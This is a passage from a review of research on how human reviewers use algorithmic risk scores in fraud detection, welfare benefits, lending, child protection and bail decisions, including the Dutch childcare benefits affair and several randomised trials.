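Human judgement fares much worse with faked videos. A reanalysis compared the judgements of 5,524 people who had watched real and fake videos with the predictions of a model that was about 65% accurate. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available from all sources together, and the people's judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the prediction as well as the video, their decisions contained about 30%. A perfect reasoner would have learned more from the model alone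 than from the decisions of people who had both the model and the evidence. The cues that people underused included a flickering face, which was visible on screen.

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 participants estimated house prices from six facts, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's. The experiment compares seeing the file alone with seeing the file and a score, though for prices instead of risks, and it had no score-only group. The researchers made two of the six facts unintelligible by renaming them "Feature X" and "Feature Y". They used two models with nearly equal accuracy, but only one drew on those two facts, so its estimates could add information that participants couldn't interpret themselves. Participants reduced their error by 6.24 percentage points with that model and by 5.96 with the other.

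Even this small difference seems to have depended on how the researchers presented the estimate. One group saw highlights showing where the model had information that people usually lack, and its reductions were 6.94 points with the more informative model and 5.31 with the other. If the groups were about equal in size, participants without highlights did slightly worse with the more informative model, with reductions of about 5.9 points against 6.3. The extra information apparently helped only when it was highlighted. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists make a related mistake when they treat an algorithm's prediction as independent of what they saw themselves.

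### Nothing to check and no reasons to give

The other main argument for showing reviewers the file holds even if they are poor at prediction. A reviewer who sees only a number has nothing to check it against. If two claimants both score 0.83 and the reviewer refuses one of them, the different outcomes have nothing to do with either person. The refused claimant also has little he can dispute. If the reason given were an unsigned tenancy agreement, he could send a signed copy, but he has no document to send in response to a score of 0.83.

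*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) sets out the political side of the argument. Judges, social workers and welfare officials apply general rules to particular people. The public expects them to treat everyone alike and also to respond to individual circumstances, and these demands conflict. An algorithm follows its rules even in situations its designers never imagined. Someone could accept that a formula makes fewer mistakes than officials and still believe the state owes people a decision that considers their circumstances and gives reasons they can contest. The law also often requires decisions to come with reasons.

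I see no contradiction between the two views, and Green himself argues that people oversee algorithms badly.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands refunds part of what parents pay for childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. From April 2013 to November 2019 the benefits office, Toeslagen, ran a risk model on applications for childcare and rent benefits. The office sent the highest-scoring applications to an official and withheld payment until the official had dealt with them, according to a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2023).

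According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored each application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors, which its developers had derived from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. Amnesty reports, based on the data protection authority's investigation, that the official got "no information as to why" an application had scored high.

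The officials in the affair reviewed the applications by hand and could ask parents for more documents, so they had evidence as well as a risk score. But they had no explanation of the score. An official who didn't know that citizenship affected it couldn't discount that effect, and reading the application more carefully would not have revealed it. When parents asked which information was wrong or missing, the tax authorities often gave no answer.

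Better explanations would not have prevented all of the harm, and Amnesty International does not blame the model for all of it. A missing signature could cost a family every payment it had received. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them an incentive to find fraud whether or not it existed. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and by that June 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

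At one stage, the authorities used the size of a parent's debt in place of evidence of intent. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent had to repay more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. The evidence of whether someone meant to deceive is in forms, letters and phone calls. The size of the debt is a poor guide, since parents on lower incomes often owed more just because they had been entitled to larger benefits.

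Toeslagen also used the scores outside the review of applications. In joint projects with other agencies, it used the scores to select 107 addresses, and for 56 of them the score was its only reason. Benefits later changed at 11 of the 107. That yield is low, but the partners investigated an address only if at least two of them had selected it, so they may never have visited some of the 107.

The results of manual review look much better for the model. Between 2014 and 2019 it selected more than 90,000 applications and changes for officials to review, 72% of them for rent benefit. Officials reduced the benefit in over two thirds of these cases and raised it in almost 6,000. But these corrections are the reviewers' decisions, so like DWP's refusals, they can't show whether the reviewers were right. In 2023 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën wrote to parliament that Toeslagen would examine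 a sample of the case files and officials' notes to see what explained the outcomes. The letter's example of a justified stop is a rent benefit claim for a home that didn't qualify. An investigator can establish that the home didn't qualify from the file, but not from the score.

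## Experiments that add a score to the file

When researchers test how a risk score affects reviewers, they usually give everyone the case file and show the score to only some of them. This design compares the file alone with the file plus the score, but it doesn't test the score alone. Participants have included professional fraud analysts, members of the public and bank credit committees.

### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

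A large online merchant uses a model to score each purchase for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. Its system automatically approves purchases that score below 500 (82% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3%). Analysts review most of the rest. They work from real case files rather than vignettes, and see the addresses, the items, the customer's device and location, and the history of the card or account.

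Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional analysts accept or reject 1,300 of the merchant's past purchases, half of them fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 with the file alone, then 200 with the score added, and the rest with explanations as well. They were right 62% of the time with the file alone but only 51% with the score added, about what they would get by chance. On the purchases that all three reviewed, they agreed 77% of the time with the file alone and 63% with the score, though these purchases made up only about an eighth of each sample.

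Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts but new purchases. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, the real rate among those the merchant's analysts review. The analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and the researchers measured how much money mistakes would cost the merchant. Analysts were now more accurate with the score than without it.

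| | 2021, file-only | 2021, file-plus-score | 2022, file-only | 2022, file-plus-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases reviewed | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 62.0% | 51.0% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Fraud caught | 35.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Honest purchases wrongly rejected | 15.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Escalated | no such option | no such option | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Average time | 59.5 s | 44.6 s | 79.2 s | 51.3 s |
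| Revenue lost to mistakes | not measured | not measured | 9.5% | 8.9% |

The different fraud rates can't explain the contradiction by themselves. If the analysts had made errors at their 2021 rates in a sample with 15% fraud, they would have been right about 77% of the time with the file alone and 72% with the score, so the score would still have looked harmful.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the 2021 sample didn't match what the analysts expected. In their normal work, most purchases with a middling score are honest, but half the purchases in the sample were fraudulent. Analysts who read the score as they normally do would have approved too much fraud. This doesn't explain why they also rejected more honest purchases.

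Chance probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. The fall in accuracy in 2021 had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time if the score made no difference. Jesus and colleagues called it significant because they had set their threshold at 10%, while many researchers use 5%. The rise in 2022 had a p-value of 0.03. The second study deserves more weight because its samples were larger and its mix of cases was realistic.

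### More accurate, but hardly cheaper

Accuracy rose by almost six percentage points in the 2022 experiment, but the money lost barely changed because the score mainly prevented the cheaper kind of mistake.

Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that approving a fraudulent purchase costs the merchant three times its value. Rejecting an honest one costs much less, because the customer may pay another way. They put the chance of losing the sale at 50%, and the chance of losing the customer's future business, worth three times the sale, at 10%. The expected cost is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value of the purchase. An honest purchase that goes through is worth four times its value, again counting future business. Their measure is

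loss = (0.8 × value of honest purchases rejected + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all honest purchases)

Suppose analysts review 1,000 purchases of equal value, 150 of them fraudulent. At the error rates in the table, they would reject 159 honest purchases and miss 77 frauds with the file alone. With the score added, they would reject 102 honest purchases and miss 76 frauds. They would make 58 fewer mistakes but miss only one fewer fraud, so the loss would fall only from 10.5% to 9.1%. In the experiment, where purchases differed in value, it fell from 9.5% to 8.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers tried many other values for the costs and never found a significant difference.

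Approving all 1,000 purchases would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with either display, but it would lose 13.2% of the revenue. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, just as it is with benefit fraud.

The score cut wrongful rejections by about a third but did not change the share of fraud caught. This is a small gain for a merchant that mainly fears fraud. A public body, such as a welfare office, might consider it a success if it thinks refusing an honest claimant is worse than overpaying a dishonest one.

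Most of the 28 seconds saved per purchase came from fewer escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each escalated purchase to cover the senior analyst's work. Escalations fell by 3.7 percentage points, which accounts for about 22 of the seconds saved. The three analysts themselves apparently became only about six seconds faster per purchase.

The researchers also counted every escalated purchase as correctly decided. Analysts with the score escalated less often, so this assumption raised their measured accuracy less. The rise in accuracy therefore slightly understates how much their own decisions improved.

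### Explanations, real and fake

Both studies tested showing an explanation along with the score. Each explanation listed the six inputs that had influenced the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The studies used three common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, to select the inputs.

In 2021, accuracy with explanations was between 57% and 60%, higher than with the score alone but lower than with the file alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain over the score alone as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. In 2022, accuracy was between 81% and 83% with explanations and 82% without. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts 14 to 16 seconds slower per purchase. The share of fraud they caught was about ten percentage points lower with each of the three explanation methods, though none of these differences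 was statistically significant.

The analysts nevertheless said they were sure of their decision more often when they were shown more: 12% of the time with the file alone, 24% with the score and between 27% and 36% with explanations. The score also made them somewhat more accurate, but the explanations increased only their confidence, as the extra facts did in Oskamp's and Slovic's studies.

Amarasinghe and colleagues then showed the analysts two kinds of fake explanation. One listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address or whether the price contained a 4. The analysts rated this information much worse, so they could tell something was wrong. But their accuracy stayed at 83% and 81%, and they did not escalate more purchases. This suggests that the explanations, real or fake, had little influence on their decisions.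 One analyst said in an interview that if an explanation made no sense, they would stop using the explanations and work faster.

It is also unclear what the real explanations showed about the model. In the 2021 study, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared, on average, less than a quarter of the six inputs they each listed for the same purchase. LIME drew on only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its explanations, so an analyst would have little reason to keep reading it.

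### Fixed order and middling scores

The analysts always saw the file alone first, then the score, then the explanations. The researchers randomly assigned purchases to displays, so no display got easier cases by design. But by the time the score appeared, the analysts had practised on hundreds of purchases, and in 2022 they had also completed the whole earlier experiment, so practice may explain part of the gain in speed and accuracy. Order also affects the results for the explanations. In 2022, the analysts saw SHAP explanations first and were slowest with them. They saw the fake explanations last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues think they had learned to ignore explanations by then.

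The range of scores is a bigger problem for applying the results elsewhere. The analysts mainly reviewed purchases with scores between 500 and 617, where the model was least sure. Two scores in that range differ little, so the number could add little to the file. The analysts were experienced users of the system, so they presumably also knew that a purchase in their queue had a middling score, even when the number was hidden. A score of 950 might have helped them more, or misled them more when it was wrong. DWP's officials review the highest-risk requests, a situation neither study covers.

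### Estimating risk and deciding what to do about it

A fraud analyst mostly needs to know whether a purchase is fraudulent. A judge deciding on pretrial release has to weigh the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. A score could improve the judge's estimate of the risk and still make the decision worse if it led the judge to give risk too much weight.

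Researchers have mostly studied this with lay people. Almost every way of presenting a score made predictions more accurate, as Green and Chen found in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Their participants, whom they recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would default. But the participants could not tell how accurate they or the scores were, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also showed racial bias in how they responded to it. These failures appeared under every display. (Experiments that plant wrong scores test more directly whether people notice errors.)

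Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested risk prediction separately from decision-making. The 2,140 participants read short profiles of either criminal defendants or applicants for government home improvement loans, and some also saw a model's risk estimate. About a quarter of the participants predicted each person's risk. The others decided whether to jail each defendant or, in the loan setting, whether to refuse each applicant. The profiles contained the facts the model used, plus race and gender for defendants, so this was again a vignette experiment with almost no contextual information.

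The researchers did not ask anyone both questions, because a request to estimate risk would itself have drawn attention to risk. Instead they averaged the predictions for each person, separately with and without the score, and treated the average as the risk that the deciders had perceived. They then fitted curves relating perceived risk to decisions. If r is perceived risk in steps of ten percentage points, the log-odds of jailing a defendant were

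−2.74 + 0.60r without the score
−3.88 + 0.87r with the score

The line with the score starts lower and rises faster, so the score increased the effect of perceived risk on the chance of jail. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of jail was about 28% without the score and 22% with it. At 60%, it was about 70% without the score and 79% with it.

For loans, seeing the score made people more cautious at every common level of risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had a 9% chance of refusal without the score and a 19% chance with it. The score's more accurate predictions also lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet participants refused about as many loans, 23% with the score and 22% without it. In a simulation where the score changed participants' risk estimates but not their attitude to risk, refusals fell to 15%.

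Participants seemed unaware of the change. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

The score reduced jailing overall, from 44.5% to 42.1%, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Green and Chen report that the gap between the two groups' jailing rates grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. The average rates they give for each group imply a smaller change, from 9.0 to 9.6 points. Their headline figure, an increase of 1.9 points due to the greater weight on risk, comes from a simulation. The gap widens in all three calculations, which is plausible. If one group has higher recorded risk, giving that risk more weight tends to widen the gap even if reviewers treat people with the same risk alike.

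The claim that the score changed people's attitude to risk is less secure than the claim that it changed their decisions, because Green and Chen never measured what the deciders thought the risk was. The people who predicted risk could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to study the score, but deciders had no such bonus. If deciders paid less attention to the score, they may have gone on believing that loan applicants were fairly risky, which would look just like greater caution in the fitted curves. Green and Chen say their data rule out the explanation that the score merely made people more confident in their estimates, but the design can't fully exclude the possibility that deciders paid less attention to the score.

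Real judges may also behave differently from online volunteers. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. When the judges saw a risk assessment, they became more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The judges may have given more weight to risk, or the assessment may just have changed how risky they thought each defendant was.

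### Credit committees that knew a score was coming

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial at BancaMia, a bank that lends to very small businesses in Colombia, most of which have no audited accounts. Its loan officers collect the evidence in person, for instance by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunchtime. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then reviews the file. If the committee can't decide, it passes the application to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, and both take up the bank's time.

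The bank's new score estimated the probability of default from the same file, including the officer's ratings of, for example, how well organised the business was. Officers judged the soft evidence first and the formula then combined their judgements, as Kuncel and colleagues recommend. Because everything in the score came from the file, Blackwell's perfect reasoner would have gained nothing from seeing the score.

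In eight branches over four months, a research assistant used a random number generator to assign each application to one of three groups as the committee began to discuss it. In 335 cases, the committee saw only the file. In 563, it also saw the score from the start. In the other 523, it made a provisional decision first, knowing that it would then see the score and could change the decision.

Committees reached a decision on 89% of applications with the file alone, 93% when they saw the score first and 95% when they saw it afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the applications, Paravisini and Schoar estimate that the score cut the number of undecided cases by about 42%. The fraud analysts also passed fewer cases to senior colleagues once they had a score. But the analysts became faster, while the committees took about 45 seconds longer, on top of an average of 4.7 minutes.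 The committees spent most of the extra time on applications that were slow to evaluate anyway, so they were probably doing more work on hard cases rather than getting distracted.

There was no clear sign that the additional decisions led to worse loans. After a year, 9.5% of the loans in the file-only group were in default, compared with about 9% in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. The selective labels problem is mild at this stage because the committees rejected fewer than 2% of the applications they decided, although loan officers had already screened out weaker applicants. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with similar branches that had no score, and found that the default rate was 1.2 percentage points lower in the eight branches. That comparison was not randomised, and the result was significant only at the 10% level.

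The trial probably understates the score's effect on the number of decisions. By the third month, committees were deciding as often without the score as with it, apparently because they had learned to estimate it. Reviewers who have seen enough scores may no longer judge from the file alone, even when the score is hidden.

In the group where the score arrived afterwards, about 75% of the increase in decisions happened before the committee saw it. The score's information can't explain this part of the increase, since the committee still had the same file as the file-only group. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the prospect of a score gave members a reason to make better use of what they already knew. An officer might hesitate to oversell a friend's business if a score is about to appear. Members might also be more willing to approve a difficult loan if they can point to the score when the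 loan goes bad. The trial doesn't show which of these explains the effect.

Making a provisional decision, which the file-only committees did not do, may itself have helped, because it is easier to commit to an answer you can still change. It can't be the whole explanation, since committees that saw the score first made no provisional decision and still decided more often than the file-only committees. But the 75% may overstate the effect of merely expecting a score.

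Committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing the score, and they never reversed a rejection. Either the score rarely conflicted with their decision, or they disregarded it when it did. The default rates in the two groups that received a score are too similar to show which explanation is right.

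## Field trials in child protection and the courts

Researchers have also tested risk scores in decisions about real families and defendants. These studies all compare decisions made from the case file alone with decisions made from the file and a score, so their only evidence on deciding by score alone comes from simulations. The law is one reason nobody tested score-only decisions in practice. In Colorado, social workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has the lowest score. They also shouldn't investigate a report about a high-scoring child if the caller describes nothing that state law counts as abuse or neglect.

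### Fewer injuries in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. When someone there reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of about six social workers usually discusses the report (called a referral) the next weekday morning. The team hears the caller's account, looks up the family's history with the agency and any criminal record, and decides whether to send an investigator. Teams sent one for about 30% of referrals. Many of the other families never found out that anyone had reported them.

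The score runs from 1 to 20 and shows how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. A regression model computes it from several hundred facts, which do not include the current allegation. The household's past contact with child protection matters most. The model has an AUC of 0.76. The scale is easy to misread because a score of 15 means a 14% chance of foster care, while a score of 20 means 48%. The screen also showed these probabilities, but teams seem to have discussed only the score. Workers could look up nearly everything the model used, so the score mainly added information about how much weight to give those facts.

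From November 2020 to March 2022, software assigned 4,681 children from 2,832 referrals to one of two groups. After hearing the caller's account, teams could see the scores of children in the first group but not the second. Children with the same mother were in the same group and stayed there if someone reported them again, so the researchers could follow them for many months. Teams didn't have to consult the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

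Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. This largely avoids the selective labels problem, since a hospital records a broken arm whether or not the agency investigated the family. The table gives the average number of visits per child, starting 30 days after the referral. The last column gives the 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, calculated from the published standard errors.

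| Type of hospital visit | Without the score | Change with the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.210 | −0.060 | −0.107 to −0.013 |
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.660 | −0.10 | −0.21 to 0.01 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.168 | −0.020 | −0.063 to 0.023 |
| Intentional injury | 0.020 | −0.007 | −0.016 to 0.002 |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 0.013 | −0.001 | −0.010 to 0.007 |

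Children whose scores the teams could see had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries. The interval runs from about 6% to 51%, so the true effect could be small or large. All five measures moved in the same direction, but only the fall in injury visits is clearly distinguishable from chance. Diagnoses of maltreatment, the most direct measure, barely changed, but they were too rare for the trial to give a reliable estimate of the effect on them.

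These figures cover only the 3,431 children referred in the first year of the trial. Grimon and Mills had not planned this restriction. They explain that workers could see everyone's score once the trial ended, which would have blurred the comparison for children who joined late. That is a sensible reason, and they report similar results for the full sample.

A few children may account for much of the benefit. Grimon and Mills combined the five measures into an index of harm, which was 0.061 standard deviations lower in the group with scores. They also found that this group had about 20 fewer children in the worst 1% of the index. If a typical child in the worst 1% was five standard deviations above the average, those 20 children would explain nearly all of the fall in the index. Preventing severe harm is a child protection agency's purpose, but when an estimate depends on so few children,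 a handful of cases could change it substantially.

The trial also had close links to the tool's developers. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool and installed it in the county. The centre supplied the scores and the record of each household's group, and Vaithianathan co-led the research programme that included the trial. Grimon and Mills work at other institutions and registered the trial in advance. They took their main outcomes from hospital records that the developers did not have, which is probably the best safeguard against bias.

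### Better choices without following the score

Teams investigated the same share of referrals with and without the score, and seeing the score did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. But they seem to have chosen better with it. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, the index of later harm was 0.074 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, a difference just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of children, so this difference suggests that teams left safer children alone when they had the score. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores and 6% in the group without.

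To explain this, Grimon and Mills examined the notes teams typed during their discussions. They argue that the score summarized the family's history, which let workers concentrate on the current allegation and how it fitted that history. When a score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time (p = 0.039).

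Grimon and Mills call this evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that. They didn't know in advance that they would get the notes, and they chose the word lists after two automated searches for patterns had found nothing. The words about time include "new" and "current" but also "prior" and "past", so the increase doesn't show that workers turned from the family's history to the present allegation. Teams also had little time to save, because they usually spent only a short part of a discussion on family history. Discussions were not measurably shorter with the score.

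The results for complicated cases fit the explanation better. If the score helps by organising a messy history, it should help most in these cases. Among the roughly half of children whose notes recorded some uncertainty, the score reduced later harm by about 0.14 standard deviations. For the other children it made no measurable difference. The pattern was the same for cases that were discussed at length and for children with recent hospital visits.

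The number itself may also have mattered little, since any score might have reminded a team to think about the family's history. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out. Testing it would require giving some teams a short written history without a score, which none of these trials did.

The score had its most striking effect on decisions about Black children with below-median scores. Teams that could not see the score were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other children with similar scores, while teams that could see it investigated both groups at about the same rate. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score gave workers the confidence not to investigate. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

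### Simulating decisions by score alone

The trial's closest test of a score by itself is a simulated rule that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills applied the rule to children whose scores the teams had not seen. Where the rule and the team agreed, hospital records already showed the outcome. For children whom only the team would investigate, the researchers assumed, in the rule's favour, that skipping the visit would have done no harm. For children whom only the rule would investigate, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit helps.

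Even on these generous terms, teams that saw both the file and the score did slightly better than the rule, unless a visit helps far more than seems plausible. The difference could be due to chance. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

A milder policy would let teams decide most cases but require them to investigate every child with a score of 20. Without access to the scores, teams had not investigated some of these children who later came to serious harm, so the requirement might have been worthwhile. With access, most of that excess harm was gone (p = 0.071 for the reduction), although teams still did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The requirement would then have prevented little further harm while increasing the number of investigations by a fifth. On this evidence, showing workers the score was more useful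 than requiring them to follow it, though both simulations concern a rule rather than a reviewer who sees only scores.

### Supervisors in Northampton and morning teams in the West

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial gave them a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps grew.

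Decisions moved towards the score in Northampton but not in Colorado. Later reports are a weaker outcome measure than injuries, because they depend on somebody noticing a problem and calling. A child in foster care has also left the home that prompted the earlier calls, so part of the fall in reports might come from the placements, whether or not the children needed them.

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county in the western United States whose computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The study had no random assignment. Its data contain about 130,000 observations of children on referrals from 2020 to 2023, but the main regressions use only 6,845. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed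 when the tool was introduced. The researchers acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. They instead compared morning and afternoon meetings, which also differed in other ways, such as the kinds of allegation they handled.

The reported effects are small. With all statistical controls included, use of the tool was associated with a fall of about nine percentage points in investigations of low-risk and medium-risk referrals, and with smaller changes elsewhere. The extra reductions in those two bands were statistically significant only at the 10% level. In the raw figures, morning teams sent more referrals for investigation than afternoon teams (48% against 37%), so even the direction of the result depends on the sample and the adjustments.

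The effects also faded, even though teams consulted the tool more often over time. Workers may have learned from the tool, as the credit committees at BancaMia apparently did, or they may have looked at the score without letting it change their minds. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. In the first case, the agency could switch the tool off for experienced staff and lose little, while in the second, it never got much from the tool.

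One of their results concerns the screen, which coloured each score from green to red by risk band, so two children with almost the same predicted risk could appear in different colours. Teams were more likely to investigate just above the line between orange and red than just below it. Two other boundaries had no clear effect, and crossing the lowest one, from very low to low risk, unexpectedly reduced investigations. Colour may influence reviewers at the top of the scale, but the pattern is too irregular to be sure.

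Two further studies add less on this question. *Algorithms and Decision-making*, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), examines decisions on reports of child maltreatment. In what appears to be an earlier version from 2022, they randomised access to a similar tool by day and team, according to Grimon and Mills. A family reported twice could therefore be in a different group each time, which makes long-term effects on children hard to measure. Grimon and Mills also cite the 2022 version as an example of people responding to a score by using one kind of intervention more and another less, because they consider one type of mistake worse.

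*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses the introduction of the Allegheny County tool to study racial gaps. Haim and Vaithianathan report that a 2023 version of the paper found smaller gaps between Black and white children in investigations, case openings and removals from home. Two of the paper's three authors lead the research programme that included the Colorado trial, so this field relies heavily on a small group of people with a stake in the tools.

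### Why the results differ

| | Who saw the score | Decision | How access varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of about six | Whether to investigate | At random, by household | Fewer injuries, same rate of investigation |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | Which cases need closer scrutiny | At random | More services and placements at high risk, fewer later reports |
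| Haim and Vaithianathan | A supervisor and up to three caseworkers | Whether and how to investigate | Morning or afternoon meeting | Fewer low-risk investigations, fading over time |

The type of decision probably explains some of the difference. When a team decides whether to visit a family, the caller's allegation and the legal standard often determine the answer, and a score based on past records is relevant to neither. Supervisors who allocate services or consider a placement have more reason to care about a family's history, so a score should influence them more.

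The outcome measure matters at least as much. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at how often teams investigated, overall and at each level of risk, they would have concluded that the score did almost nothing. They found the benefit only when they checked the children's hospital records. Haim and Vaithianathan mainly measured decisions, so the small effects they found don't rule out a larger effect on which children got help.

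Preparation may also have played a part. The Colorado workers helped design the tool, knew what it left out, and practised on examples in which the score was misleading. They also had to reach a unanimous decision, which gave anyone who doubted the score a chance to say so.

### One judge in Dane County

The field trial in the courts took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing there, a judge decides whether to release him on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment provides two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime. It also includes a warning flag for violent crime and a recommended type of bail. The judge also has a police affidavit about the arrest and may hear from the defence lawyer about the defendant's family and job.

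*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from mid-2017 to 2019. The judge received the assessment only in even-numbered cases. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, so this was close to random assignment. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper.

| | Assessment withheld | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
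| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

In cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it about 30% of the time and matched it about 70% of the time. These figures measure only agreement, because the judge could not follow or override a recommendation the judge had not seen. When the judge did see the recommendation, the override rate was 24.5%.

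Imai and colleagues conclude that the assessment had little impact on the judge's decisions, which is true only on average. The share of defendants who faced cash bail hardly changed, but the judge demanded cash more often when the tool recommended it and less often when it didn't. Disagreement between the judge and the tool fell from 30.1% to 24.5%, which would be unlikely to happen by chance if the cases are independent (p is about 0.006).

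Whether the decisions got better is harder to establish, because of the selective labels problem. Imai and colleagues get round it by using the random assignment. Both groups should contain the same share of harmless defendants, meaning people who would not offend if released on a signature bond. If the judge releases more of them when the assessment is available, exactly that many fewer must have faced cash bail needlessly. The researchers can therefore calculate

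change in cost = change in missed offenders + w × change in needless cash bail

where w is how bad a needless demand for cash is compared with a missed offender. The change in needless cash bail is the change in harmless people released, with the sign reversed.

The share of all defendants who got a signature bond and then committed a new crime was 22.4% without the assessment and 21.3% with it. The share who got a signature bond and did not commit a new crime was 52.4% without the assessment and 53.1% with it. If giving a signature bond to someone who offends is as bad as denying one to someone who would not, the assessment reduced errors by a little under two percentage points. By the same calculation, it increased errors for missed court dates by just under one point.

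Neither change is distinguishable from zero, which is why Imai and colleagues say the assessment did not improve decisions. But the 95% interval for new crime runs from about nine points fewer errors to more than five points more, so a moderately useful tool could easily have produced this result.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation automatically, but they could calculate only upper and lower limits because the trial had no such group. They conclude that the judge, with or without the assessment, did better than the tool alone if needless cash bail counts as a serious error. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%, and the tool alone would have made more needless demands on non-white defendants. These results count against that set of recommendations more than against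 the scores. The same scores might do better if a court set a higher threshold for recommending cash bail.

Only one judge took part, so the trial can't show how other judges would respond. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a judge who sees a score in only half the cases may ignore it, because people like to decide similar cases in a similar way. In one of their models, a judge starts following recommendations only when the share of cases with a score passes some threshold. If the threshold were 60%, a trial that showed scores in half the cases would find no effect, even if the judge would follow every recommendation once the court used the tool in every case.

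The judge in Dane County evidently made some use of the assessment, but the trial may still understate the effect of full use. The same objection applies to the Colorado trial, where teams had scores for only some families. Grimon and Mills tested whether results changed on days when more families had scores and found no sign that they did.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Other research on courts covers many judges but lacks random assignment. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. In a 2018 study, Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. This resembles the fading effect that Haim and Vaithianathan report and suggests that a trial of a few months could overstate a score's long-term influence.

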